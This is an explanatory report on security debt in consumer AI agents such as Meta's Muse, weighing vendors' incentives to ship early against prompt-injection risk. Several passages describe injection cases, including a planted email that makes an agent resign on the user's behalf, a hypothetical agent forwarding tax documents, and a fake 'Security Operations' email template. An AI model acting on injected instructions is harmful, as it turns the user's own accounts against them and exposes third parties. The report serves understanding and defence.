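# Security debt in consumer AI agents shipped for user growth

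## What is security debt in a consumer AI agent?

A consumer AI agent is a product for the general public in which an AI model acts for the user through connected accounts, a browser or a computer. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are two recent examples. Security debt is security work that a vendor left undone at release, which exposes users to possible harm until the vendor finishes it. Programmers have spoken of debt in software since the early 1990s. In an agent, this debt can harm users personally because the product may read their mail and pay with their card.

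### One task: sorting an inbox

Suppose a user asks an agent to go through today's mail, file the newsletters and draft replies where a message needs one.

The user first has to connect the mailbox, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an app access to an account without handing over the password. The app receives a token, a string of characters that it sends with every request. The token carries one or more "scopes", which define what the app may do. Google's documentation for Gmail lists a scope for viewing messages and settings, another for sending, and a wider one for modifying the mailbox, which covers reading, composing and sending. The widest scope adds permanent deletion that skips the trash. An agent that moves messages will tend to request the modify scope, so a user who wanted messages filed has also given it permission to send email.

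Gmail's servers have no way to identify which of these powers the user meant to grant. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that all actions within a token's scope look the same to the server. Spending limits have a similar gap. A cap of $500 per transaction does not stop an agent from paying $499 when the user said $100.

Next the agent fetches the messages and puts their text into the model's context, the running text from which it produces its output. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, uses almost exactly this task. The user tells OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to check the five most recent emails and reply, and the body of an attacker's email enters the context as the result of a tool call. The attacker's template looks like an ordinary work email from "Security Operations" asking for action on an access check.

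OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes what can happen when a model follows an injected instruction. In a hypothetical case, an agent asked to summarise unread mail forwards the user's tax documents to a stranger. In a demonstration, OpenAI's own attack software planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI then used the attack to harden the product.

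An attacker usually needs the agent to call tools that the user's task does not require, as when a request to summarise mail ends in a payment. *AttriGuard* (2026) builds a defence on this observation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, lists three conditions that together make the theft of private data much more likely: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. An inbox agent meets all three from its first day. A vendor could restrict outgoing mail to approved recipients, but then the agent could not answer a new customer, which may be why the user installed it.

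### Prompt injection and the barriers around it

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in content the agent reads so that it acts for the attacker instead of the user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes this as a problem of authority, in which text influences the agent even though its source has no right to direct it. The attacker can do this by sending an email, without touching the user's device.

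Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary web form. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping the input separate, so the database never treats it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting the same fix for prompt injection. A language model predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, and it doesn't keep the user's request separate from data such as a stranger's email. Developers can reduce the risk by training the model to give the user's words priority or by marking the email as data. David C doubts that either will ever eliminate the risk, and OpenAI has said much the same.

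Vendors can also put barriers around the model. Three come up often in discussions of agents, and each stops less than its name suggests.

**The same-origin policy** is the browser rule that stops one website from reading another website's data. web.dev's *Same-origin policy* defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host and port, so even the http and https versions of one site count as different origins. The policy prevents a script on a forum page from reading a bank statement open in another tab. But it applies to websites and their scripts, so it does not stop an agent that views pages and clicks as the user does from reading the statement and typing it into the forum page.

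**A virtual machine** is a computer created in software and isolated from others on the same hardware. A vendor or user can confine an agent to one, so that if the agent deletes every file it can find, the files on the user's laptop are unaffected. The software developer Simon Willison passes on advice from the security researcher Johann Rehberger to run unattended coding agents this way and to keep credentials out of their reach. An inbox agent can follow only the first part of that advice, because it needs access to the mailbox to do its job.

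**Permissions** are the rules about which data and functions a program may use. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its job requires. This protects against injection even when the model has been fooled, because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, nobody can hijack an agent into sending email if it has no way to send email. In practice, programs often get far more access than they need. *OAuthHub* (2026) gives the example of WellyBox, an app that scans mail for receipts, which needs the receipt attachments but gets every email plus the account's filters and labels. Agents also use more privilege than they need when it is available. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests covering 544 scenarios, in which six of eleven agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

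Phones have asked users for permissions app by app for years. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes something similar for an agent's skills and tools, but finds that fine-grained control is still uncommon. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) sorts permission systems by how they are enforced. In the weakest systems, nothing outside the agent enforces the rules. The user writes "never send without asking me" and relies on the model to comply. A hostile email that can redirect the model can presumably also make it ignore that instruction.

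### Where the word "debt" comes from

In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Ward Cunningham (1992) compared shipping first-time code to going into debt, to explain why a team should keep rewriting code that already worked. The team ships the product sooner and repays the debt later with a rewrite. Until then, it pays interest in the time it loses working with code that is not quite right. Cunningham thought a little debt was healthy, but worried that unpaid debt could bring a whole engineering organisation to a halt.

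Chris Wysopal (2011), in *Application Security Debt and Application Interest Rates*, extended the idea to security flaws. Geer and Wysopal (2013), in *Security Debt*, added that security differs because attackers exploit vulnerabilities on purpose, while people run into ordinary bugs by accident. They compare security debt to a loan that someone hostile has bought and can call in at the worst possible moment. A firm may therefore go two years without losses from a vulnerability and then incur all of them in a weekend.

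Definitions of the term have since diverged. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, uses it broadly in *Security Debt* for the risk that builds up from outdated systems, postponed fixes and underfunded security programmes. Veracode, a company that sells code testing, uses it more narrowly in its *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) for known flaws still open after more than a year. By Veracode's measure, 82% of organisations carry security debt, up from 74% a year earlier, and 49% of applications do, up from 42%.

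The narrow measure is useful because it can be counted, but it suits consumer agents poorly. The figure for applications covers only those active for at least a year, so it excludes an agent released this autumn. A code scanner is also unlikely to flag a mailbox permission that is too broad or a model that follows strangers' instructions. The broad definition counts debt from release and includes these problems, but it is much harder to measure.

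### Three kinds of debt

**Implementation debt** consists of ordinary bugs in the product's code or settings, which a patch can remove. For example, the inbox agent might ask for confirmation before it sends a message, but skip this step for messages with more than ten recipients because of a coding error. An engineer could fix this in an afternoon.

**Design debt** consists of missing separation or excessive permissions, and the vendor can remove it only by redesigning the product. For example, an agent has design debt if the same model reads mail from strangers and holds the token that sends mail, even if every line of code is correct. David C recommends that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger has no right to send mail in the user's name, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't either. To follow this rule,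 the vendor would have to split the product into parts, give up some features and ask every user to reconnect the mailbox. Workable designs exist. The Frontier Model Forum describes one called CaMeL, which turns the user's command into a small restricted program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text in an email cannot silently become a command.

**Robustness debt** is the model's remaining tendency to obey hostile instructions, for which no complete fix is known. If a model obeys one hostile email in 200, an attacker who emails a million users would get into about 5,000 mailboxes.

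Real models can do better than this invented one. In June 2026 Willison reported on a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw assistant to make it reveal a secret, and nobody succeeded. The result is impressive but still a weak guarantee. Even if the attempts were independent, which they surely were not, zero successes in 6,000 would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in 2,000, or 500 mailboxes in a million. A more skilled attacker might also do better than the volunteers, as Willison cautions.

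Calling a model's behaviour "debt" stretches the original idea, but there is precedent for it. In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) trace how each of 31 known types of debt in AI systems shows up in agents. They conclude that the debt extends to an agent's behaviour and its interactions with tools. Their mapping is conceptual, and they leave measurement to later research.

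*Assessing Smart Contracts Security Technical Debts* (2021) defines the principal of security debt as the gap between the ideal decision and the actual one, and the interest as the extra effort of closing that gap. For a product people already use, the interest must also include the damage attackers do before the gap is closed.

| Kind of debt | Principal | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | The work of finding the bug and shipping a patch | Losses from attacks on the bug, and emergency work afterwards |
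| Design | The rebuild, including new permissions from every user | More damage from every other flaw, and a rebuild that gets dearer as features pile up |
| Robustness | Unknown, since nobody has a method that would clear it | Losses from injections that succeed, and testing and retraining with no end date |

### Exposure

Exposure is the number of users running a flawed product multiplied by the number of days the flaw stays open. If the number of users changes from day to day, exposure is the sum of the daily counts. A bug that reaches 10 million users and stays open for three days produces 30 million user-days of exposure. The same bug in a trial with 20,000 users produces 1.8 million user-days if it stays open for 90 days. The second vendor took longer to fix the bug but created less exposure because it had far fewer users.

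Exposure measures opportunities for attack, not actual attacks. It also gives the same weight to a user who connected an empty test account as to one who connected twenty years of mail. For robustness debt, exposure has no end date, so the total rises for as long as people use the product, and the vendor can only reduce the danger on each day.

### Where the metaphor fails

The borrower normally pays the interest on a debt, as Cunningham's team did in lost hours. With a consumer agent, the vendor gets the early launch, but much of the harm falls on users, for example when their tax documents end up with a stranger. Geer and Wysopal observed in 2013 that software licences disclaim fault and courts have tended to uphold them, so suppliers can behave as though the interest rate were close to zero. Vendors do still have to clean up after an incident, and they may lose customers. The harm can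 also reach people who never agreed to anything, such as a friend who emailed the user about an illness.

Robustness debt fits the comparison with a loan even less well, because nobody knows how to repay it. David C advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and considering whether a language model is the right tool if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A vendor that promises to fix problems after launch may well do so for a coding error or even a bad design, but it can promise only to reduce the model's own susceptibility to attack.

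Vendors often take on security debt without deciding to, though the word "debt" suggests a choice. *A Taxonomy for Understanding the Security Technical Debts in Blockchain Based Systems* (2019) and *Security Debt* (Martinez, Quintano and colleagues, 2021) both count debt that developers take on unintentionally. The user's risk is the same either way, but intent matters a good deal when judging the vendor. If the skipped confirmation in the example escaped competent testing, the vendor shipped a flaw nobody knew of. The vendor knowingly holds that debt once a researcher reports the flaw and the vendor puts off the repair.

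Prompt injection is different because it has had a name since 2022. A company that launched a mail-reading agent in 2025 or 2026 could not call the weakness a surprise, even if nobody there had foreseen the particular email used in an attack. Some vendors openly acknowledged the risk. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) warned users that asking an agent to answer their overnight email could result in an attacker getting their bank statements. It advised them to give the agent narrow instructions and check each confirmation carefully. This disclosure is useful, but it leaves users with part of the security work.

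## Why can it pay a company to ship before security is ready?

A vendor may earn more by releasing an agent it knows has unfinished security work than by waiting. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave the classic explanation in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), where he blamed insecure systems on bad incentives at least as much as on bad technology.

### Anderson's argument

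A software vendor gains a great deal by arriving early, because software markets tend to end up with one dominant firm. Three features push them that way. The first copy of a program may cost millions to make and later copies almost nothing. Many programs become more useful as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. When developers came to expect the PC to outsell the Mac, they wrote for the PC first, the extra software drew more buyers to the PC, and the Mac lost most of its markets. Users who leave a product also face a switching cost, in money or in time spent learning a new one. Anderson traces Microsoft's supposed habit of shipping on Tuesday and getting it right by version 3 to the advantage of arriving early, and calls it "perfectly rational behaviour" in many such markets.

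Strict security can also slow growth directly. A platform needs outside developers, and access controls make their work harder. Windows 95 shipped with little or no security support. Windows NT had proper access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges.

Buyers mostly can't tell which vendor is more careful about security, so they have little way to reward that care. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are left on the market. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. Similarly, a software vendor that spends a month making its product more secure can't charge for that work if the product looks just like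 a rival's.

The rest of the argument is about who pays when security fails. Anderson had surveyed fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that rejected a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. A later survey by Anderson and Moore treats such misaligned incentives, and costs that fall on outsiders, as foundations of the field.

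### How well it fits agents

Network effects look weaker for a personal agent than for an operating system, because an agent sorts a mailbox about equally well whether it has one user or 10 million. The most popular agent may still benefit indirectly if websites and app makers build connections for it first. Serving another user isn't nearly free either, because every task uses computing power. Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine that holds both the agent and the user's data, according to the Associated Press' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026).

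Lock-in may be a stronger reason to ship early. After a year, an agent may have stored which airline its user avoids and how the user likes to write to a difficult client, and a rival's agent would have to start without that information. Memory is already a selling point. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta's newer models help its agents remember details. Connected accounts probably do less to discourage switching. The mail stays with the mail provider, and approving access for a new agent takes a minute or two, though someone who has connected a dozen services might keep putting it off. Memory could be portable too, since a user can ask the old agent to write out what it has stored and give the text to the new one. Muse and Dots launched only this autumn, so it's too early to know how many users will switch.

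Even a modest switching cost would matter to the vendor. Anderson cites a result from network economics that a company's customer base is worth about as much as the total cost its customers would face in switching to a competitor. If leaving costs each user $50 in time and effort, 800,000 users are worth about $40 million.

Meta's leaders seem to have thought it important to launch early. 凤凰网's *Meta发布AI智能体Muse* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The New York Times, says that Meta held Muse back for months over security concerns. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg met with two senior deputies to discuss Instinct, a 14-person startup whose agent was catching on quickly. Three people with knowledge of the meeting said Zuckerberg feared Meta would lose its edge and decided that Muse could launch despite the risks. A Meta spokesperson denied that Instinct had changed the plans and said the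 delays had helped the company get everything right, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Zuckerberg ignorou riscos de segurança para acelerar lançamento do Muse, diz jornal* (2026). Muse launched on 8 September, three weeks before OpenAI announced Dots. That lead matters little if users can switch easily, so the episode is better evidence of what executives fear than of how strongly users are locked in.

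An agent's security is even harder for buyers to judge than a used car's engine. On launch day, Meta published *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a 20-minute read on the agent's design meant to help people judge how, and how much, they could trust it. Experts can look for flaws in such a description, but ordinary users can't check that the product matches it, and a careless vendor could publish something equally reassuring. Outside evaluation is the usual remedy, but Anderson warns that vendors who choose and pay their own evaluators will look for the most lenient one. Unlike the sellers of Akerlof's used cars, agent vendors are also partly uninformed about what they sell. No vendor knows exactly how often its model would follow instructions in a skilled attacker's email, so it may sell an insecure agent in good faith.

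The argument about who bears the losses carries over best to consumer AI agents. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts in which Meta employees worried that Muse could be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. If an agent does that, it harms the person whose messages leak, but it affects the vendor only through complaints, lawsuits or lost customers.

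Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta hurried to fix a way of escaping the virtual machine that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases. The flaw threatened Meta itself, so this urgency fits Anderson's argument, but one repair can't show that Meta would have left a flaw unfixed if it endangered only users.

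Users may underinvest in security too. Anderson cites economist Hal Varian's point that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computer but not even $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon. Similarly, users who connect an agent to their mailbox may not give much thought to the privacy of the people who emailed them.

### Sell first, fix later

Anderson's argument explains the hurry but leaves out that the firm can repair the product later. Arora, Caulkins and Telang's *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006) models a firm that chooses when to release a program and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same whether 1,000 people install it or 10 million, so the cost per copy falls as sales grow. A carmaker with faulty brakes, by contrast, has to pay for work on every car. The larger the software market, the more reason the firm has to release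 early with more bugs and patch later.

A simplified version, which is not the paper's own model, fits in one line. Suppose the product has *n* users. Waiting *t* weeks costs the vendor *v* per user per week. Repairing the flaws after release costs an extra fixed sum *F* compared with repairing them before. Waiting would have prevented harm of *h* per user, of which the vendor bears a share *s*. Shipping now pays if

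*n·v·t* > *F* + *n·s·h*, or, per user, *v·t* > *F/n* + *s·h*.

Suppose a four-week delay would cost a vendor $4 per user. Shipping now would add $5 million to the cost of repairs, and the vendor would bear $3 per user of the resulting harm. With a million users, shipping now costs $8 per user, more than the delay, so the vendor waits. With 10 million users, it costs only $3.50 per user, so the vendor ships. The two options cost the same at 5 million users. If the vendor's share of the harm were above $4 per user, it would wait however large the market became.

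In the model, a software monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, probably because it considers its own revenue but ignores some of the benefit users would get from having the product sooner. It still ships with more bugs than a comparable monopolist selling physical goods, and invests more in support afterwards.

Competition leads companies to ship earlier. In a 2003 working paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang add a second firm to the same model and find that the firm offering customers more value always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product starts out with more bugs, but customers gain from earlier access and better patching. Because the monopolist ships later than is best for society, some of this speedup is beneficial. Nobody has measured the benefits and harms that determine whether competing agent vendors are shipping near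 the best date or much too early.

The model also assumes that a company can repair security debt later at a roughly fixed cost. That assumption fits implementation debt, but fixing design debt may require every user to reconnect a mailbox and approve new permissions. Robustness debt can't be fully repaired, however much the company spends. A patch also doesn't help users whose tax documents have already been stolen.

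A bug caught in the first week after launch endangers far fewer people than one caught in the tenth, because fewer people are using the product. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, point out that earlier models, including the one above, leave this growth in adoption out of the release decision.

Many agents run on the vendor's own servers. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) models this arrangement and finds that a vendor that hosts its software does best by releasing it earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller proportion of them than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves. This is true even though the hosting vendor bears a larger share of the cost of defects. Even so, the number of defects left after patching may be lower than would be efficient for society. Choudhary (2007), in *Comparison of Software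 Quality Under Perpetual Licensing and Software as a Service*, concludes more encouragingly that subscriptions give the seller more reason to invest in quality. The vendor's share of the losses matters, but predicting the release date also requires knowing the rest of the business model.

### What a four-week delay is worth

A hypothetical vendor has an agent ready to launch. Four more weeks of security work would cost it $40 million in lost growth and cut the expected harm, mostly to users, from $100 million to $30 million.

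Waiting therefore prevents $70 million of harm. If the vendor bears 20% of the harm, it saves only $14 million by waiting, so it ships. To make waiting worthwhile, its share would have to be more than 40/70, or about 57%. The threshold is the growth lost divided by the harm prevented, so it moves with the competition:

| Growth lost by waiting | Share of harm above which the vendor waits |
|---|---|
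| $10 million | 14% |
| $40 million | 57% |
| $60 million | 86% |
| $80 million | None: it ships even if it bears all the harm |

*The effect of liability and patch release on software security* (2011) finds that the effectiveness of liability depends heavily on how losses vary among customers, so a single percentage is a crude measure.

The vendor's lost growth is only partly a loss to society. Suppose $30 million of the $40 million is profit from people who would sign up with a rival instead. Economists call this part a transfer, because the rival gains what the vendor loses. Society loses only the other $10 million. If nobody else is affected, society gains $60 million from the delay, while the vendor is $26 million worse off. The two parts are hard to separate using share prices. Chen, Ho and Ik's *The Wealth Effect of New Product Introductions on Industry Rivals* lists several studies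 in which companies gained market value by announcing new products, but those gains don't show how much value came from competitors.

Suppose the rival has an equally unfinished agent and the same costs. If both vendors wait, neither takes users from the other, and each loses $10 million but saves $14 million, for a net gain of $4 million. If only one waits, it loses a net $26 million, while the one that ships gains the other's $30 million. Each does better by shipping whatever the other does, so both ship and neither gets the $4 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a delay binding both vendors would solve it even if each still bore only 20% of the harm.

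The calculation rests on the assumption that people who go to the rival are no worse off there. If the rival's agent is less secure, some of the $70 million in harm counted as prevented would still happen, but on the rival's product. A careful vendor could then reasonably argue that it protects more people by launching on time.

### The case for releasing early

Real use exposes flaws that testers miss. In August and Niculescu's model, the number of new bugs found each day is the number still undiscovered multiplied by a detection rate. Before release, that rate comes from the firm's own testing. After release, it is the number of users multiplied by the share who send error reports and by how much each of them contributes. Ten million people who each contribute very little can find more bugs than a test team. By 2010, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash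 reports a day. Microsoft said error reports helped it address 29% of the errors involving Windows XP and its applications in one service pack.

Releasing software faster does not necessarily make it worse. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (2012) studied Firefox and found that with shorter release cycles, users did not experience significantly more bugs after release, and developers fixed bugs faster. However, users ran into bugs sooner after starting the program. Firefox was also already a mature browser, and each quick release contained fewer changes, so the finding is weak evidence about the first version of a new agent.

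Crash reports are also a poor model for security. A program that crashes can send a report automatically, but an agent that obeys a planted instruction may appear to have worked normally, so someone has to look for the flaw. After Muse's launch, an outside researcher found a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine and reported it through Meta's bug bounty, which pays for privately reported flaws, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). The release helped Meta learn of the flaw, but it also gave criminals the same chance to find it.

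A vendor also doesn't need millions of users to learn from them. In August and Niculescu's model, the firm bears a "goodwill" cost for unhappy customers, which grows with the number of remaining bugs times the number of users. A bug found while there are few users therefore costs less than one that stays until there are many. In some cases, more error reporting even makes it better to release later. This favours a staged rollout over a launch to everyone at once, with the vendor starting with a small group and adding users as the problems get fixed.

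A defender of early release could also doubt that four weeks of bug-hunting would achieve much. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (The paper gives 100,000 and 10%, which don't follow from its own inputs. The correct figures make its point stronger.)

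If an agent resembles this product, a month of extra testing barely helps. But the paper also suggests exceptions, such as when a single fix removes a whole class of bugs or when the security-critical part is small enough to check thoroughly. Delay is worth more when the vendor uses it to fix design flaws. For example, a vendor might spend the month removing the agent's ability to send mail without approval, which would protect users from many attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

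Waiting also deprives people of the agent's benefits. Suppose the agent in the example would have saved a million people half an hour a week each. Over a four-week delay they lose 2 million hours, worth $40 million at $20 an hour. Adding the $10 million of lost growth that isn't a transfer, the delay costs society $50 million and prevents $70 million of harm, so it is still worthwhile. If the agent saves a full hour a week, the cost rises to $90 million and early release is better. The cost would be lower if some of those people used a rival's agent in the meantime. The case for waiting therefore depends on how useful the agent is, and vendors have an incentive to be optimistic about that.

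### Does reputation do the job?

If customers and investors punish insecure products, the vendor already bears more of the harm than it first appears. Economists have looked for this effect with event studies, which compare a company's share price after some news with the price expected from the wider market's movement. They attribute the difference to the news.

Anthony Bettini of the security firm McAfee found that Microsoft's shares were routinely lower on the days it released its regular patches. TechCentral.ie's *Security disclosures tip the stock market* (2008) describes the movements, however, as relatively minor and short-lived.

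Investors seem to punish late products more than insecure ones. In a sample of 101 firms, Hendricks and Singhal's *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1997) found that announcing a delay cut market value by an average of 5.25%, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars. A Georgia Tech release lists software and hardware among the industries that delays hurt most, and in it Singhal says that firms in both face short product life cycles and intense competition.

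The two findings are hard to compare. Microsoft's patch days follow a regular schedule, so investors expect them, while the delay study covers firms that missed a date they had promised. Investors may have read the delay announcements as a sign of deeper trouble. A vendor that never names a launch date can take four more weeks without announcing anything.

Even a small fall in share price can cost a large vendor a lot. If news of a serious flaw took 0.5% off the value of a $100 billion company, the loss would be $500 million, far more than the $40 million of growth in the example. The vendor's decision, however, depends on how much of the expected loss the extra four weeks of hardening would remove. Lowering the chance of a damaging disclosure by five percentage points would save an expected $25 million, so the vendor would still ship, while lowering it by ten points would save $50 million,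 so the vendor would wait. The saving could be close to nothing if the share price recovers within days, as Bettini's work suggests it might. Reputation might be enough to change a large vendor's decision, but the share-price evidence is too imprecise to count on it.

Reputational damage also deters a company only when people hear about the harm and can trace it. A user whose card details leak may never connect the fraud to an email that an agent read two months earlier. Arora, Telang and Hao (2008) modelled the period between the discovery of a flaw and its publication, and showed that vendors typically release patches later than would be best for society. A body that sets a deadline for publication can make them patch sooner. Competition can also help. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010) found that vendors patched faster when more of them shared a flaw. So competition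 for users may lead a company to ship an agent too early but also to fix its known bugs sooner.

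## How do free tiers, default installs and bundling enlarge the debt?

Free tiers, default installs and bundling can expose millions of new users to a product's flaws within weeks, before the vendor has found the worst ones.

Free tiers, default installs and bundling can also make some repairs harder by adding users. If a redesign requires 10 million users to reconnect their mailboxes, a great many will put it off or give up on the product. Growth therefore makes design debt harder to fix and increases the harm done in the meantime.

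### Free tiers

Most Muse users pay nothing. 钛媒体's *Meta已经想清楚Muse靠什么赚钱* (2026) reports that the free plan allows about 100 million tokens of text a week. On an iPhone, $20 a month buys 500 million tokens a week and $100 buys 3 billion. The same plans cost $16 and $80 on the web. Meta expects most people to stay on the free tier, as TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* also reports.

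Meta has said fairly openly that businesses will eventually pay for Muse's computing. Zuckerberg said in a keynote that "over time we will profit by taking a small fee from transactions" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Muse’s mission*). On Meta's earnings call of 21 October, he added that businesses would pay this fee (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Meta usually builds a large audience first and looks for revenue later. When an analyst asked whether it could afford to do so with a product this expensive to run, Zuckerberg replied that Meta would work on revenue "somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook" (Sunny K S, *Meta's Muse AI*).

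For now, Meta's documented plan is to fund Muse through commission and subscriptions, not advertising. Neely, an outside consultant, correctly predicted in *Meta free-agent economics* (2026) that Meta would take a cut of each sale, but also expected income from sponsored recommendations and preferred merchants. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has since told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Muse contains no ads and that Meta has no plans for them, as 李 reports in *高管揭示Meta AI订阅变现新路*. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) also promises that Muse doesn't share people's conversations, or the data in their virtual machines, with Meta's ad systems. Meta could change either policy later.

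Commission gives Meta a mixed incentive on security. People who lose money through an agent will probably stop shopping with it, so Meta has good reason to protect payments. Meta also needs merchants to take part. It is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard for secure dealings between a customer's agent and a shop's agent, and its finance chief, Susan Li, expects more businesses to join once agents have been shown to operate safely. Meta earns no commission on a user's old email, so commission gives it less reason to protect that data.

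The fee also gives Meta a reason to make buying quick. Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta's apps already earn "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user and that Muse should eventually earn more. The average purchase through Muse is a little over $200. Meta hasn't published its fee, but if it were 2%, a user would have to make 75 purchases of $200 a year, or about three every two weeks, to bring in $300. A confirmation screen before each purchase protects the user from a hijacked agent, but it also gives them a moment to change their mind. Muse asks before it buys, and there's no public evidence that Meta has weakened this check to raise sales, though the temptation to do so will grow with the revenue.

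A free plan probably also changes who is exposed. Someone who pays $20 a month for an agent has presumably given it some thought. A free agent also attracts people who are just curious, few of whom will have heard of prompt injection. Meta advertises that Muse needs no technical experience.

Attackers can also sign up for free accounts. If testing one hostile email took 50,000 tokens, the weekly allowance would cover 2,000 tests. This is a limited advantage, since a serious criminal could easily afford a subscription.

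Free access adds users, which in the last section's simplified model favours shipping now and patching later. But if a free user is worth less to the vendor than a subscriber, the vendor loses less per user with each week of delay, which favours waiting. Zuckerberg's forecast suggests Meta doesn't think its free users are worth less.

### How Perplexity made Comet free

Perplexity, an AI search company, released its AI browser Comet on 9 July 2025, at first mainly to subscribers of its $200-a-month plan and some people invited from a waiting list. Brave, a rival browser maker, then publicly disclosed a prompt injection flaw in Comet. On 2 October, Perplexity made Comet free worldwide.

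Perplexity's browser initially required a $2,400-a-year subscription, which worked like a staged rollout, whether or not Perplexity intended it. Few people will pay that much for a browser, so few were exposed to its early flaws. Once it became free, anyone could install it, including the people on a waiting list that Perplexity put in the millions.

In an April 2025 interview, months before the launch, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said one reason for building a browser was to get data on what people do outside Perplexity's own app, so that it could build better advertising profiles of them. (Perplexity moved away from advertising in early 2026, citing users' trust.) Wanting this data explains why the company would want many users, but not why it cut the price when it did. Competition is the likelier reason for the timing, though this is an inference. Google had begun adding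 its Gemini assistant to Chrome in September, and OpenAI released its own AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas, less than three weeks after Comet became free.

Anyone could download OpenAI's Atlas browser, but at launch only paying subscribers could use agent mode, in which the model clicks and types for the user. A vendor can therefore give away a browser to win users while limiting the riskiest feature to a smaller group.

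### Muse's growth and the exposure it created

Muse reached 5 million downloads in its first 22 days, a mark only 23 apps had ever passed so quickly, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal Meta data showing that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. Zuckerberg said that by 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent, and a quarter of them used it daily.

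Suppose a flaw was present on launch day and Meta fixed it on day 22. This is a hypothetical flaw, separate from the ones researchers found in Muse. If downloads rose evenly from zero to 5 million, the average over the period was 2.5 million, so the flaw's exposure was

½ × 5,000,000 × 22 = 55 million download-days.

If Meta had capped Muse at 100,000 users, exposure over the 22 days could not have exceeded 2.2 million user-days, a factor of 25 less than under the open launch. With the cap, the flaw could have stayed open for 550 days before exposure matched 22 days of the open launch.

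When downloads rise evenly, exposure grows with the square of the time to repair, because each extra day adds new users and leaves existing ones exposed for longer. Fixing the flaw on day 11 would have cut exposure by three-quarters. Sensor Tower estimates that Muse passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). If Meta had taken until day 40 to fix the flaw, exposure would have more than tripled.

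| Launch | Day of the fix | Exposure in download-days |
|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 11 | About 14 million |
| Open to everyone | 22 | About 55 million |
| Open to everyone | 40 | About 190 million |
| Capped at 100,000 | 22 | At most 2.2 million |
| Capped at 100,000 | 40 | At most 4 million |

Muse's growth was uneven. 钛媒体 cites Sensor Tower estimates of about 730,000 downloads by day 10 and more than 2.5 million by day 13. Assuming steady growth between those counts, and then to 5 million by day 22, gives about 42 million download-days. The first count may cover only iPhones in the United States, and without it the total is about 50 million. The even-growth figure is therefore somewhat too high, but not by enough to change the comparison with a cap.

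The larger problem is that many people who download the app stop using it. Sensor Tower found that only 30% of American users were still using it after seven days. According to 凤凰网, Muse had about 1.8 million daily users and 6.6 million downloads in early October, a ratio close to Zuckerberg's one in four. At one in four, 55 million download-days would amount to around 14 million days of use. Download counts also exclude people who use Muse only on the web or in WhatsApp.

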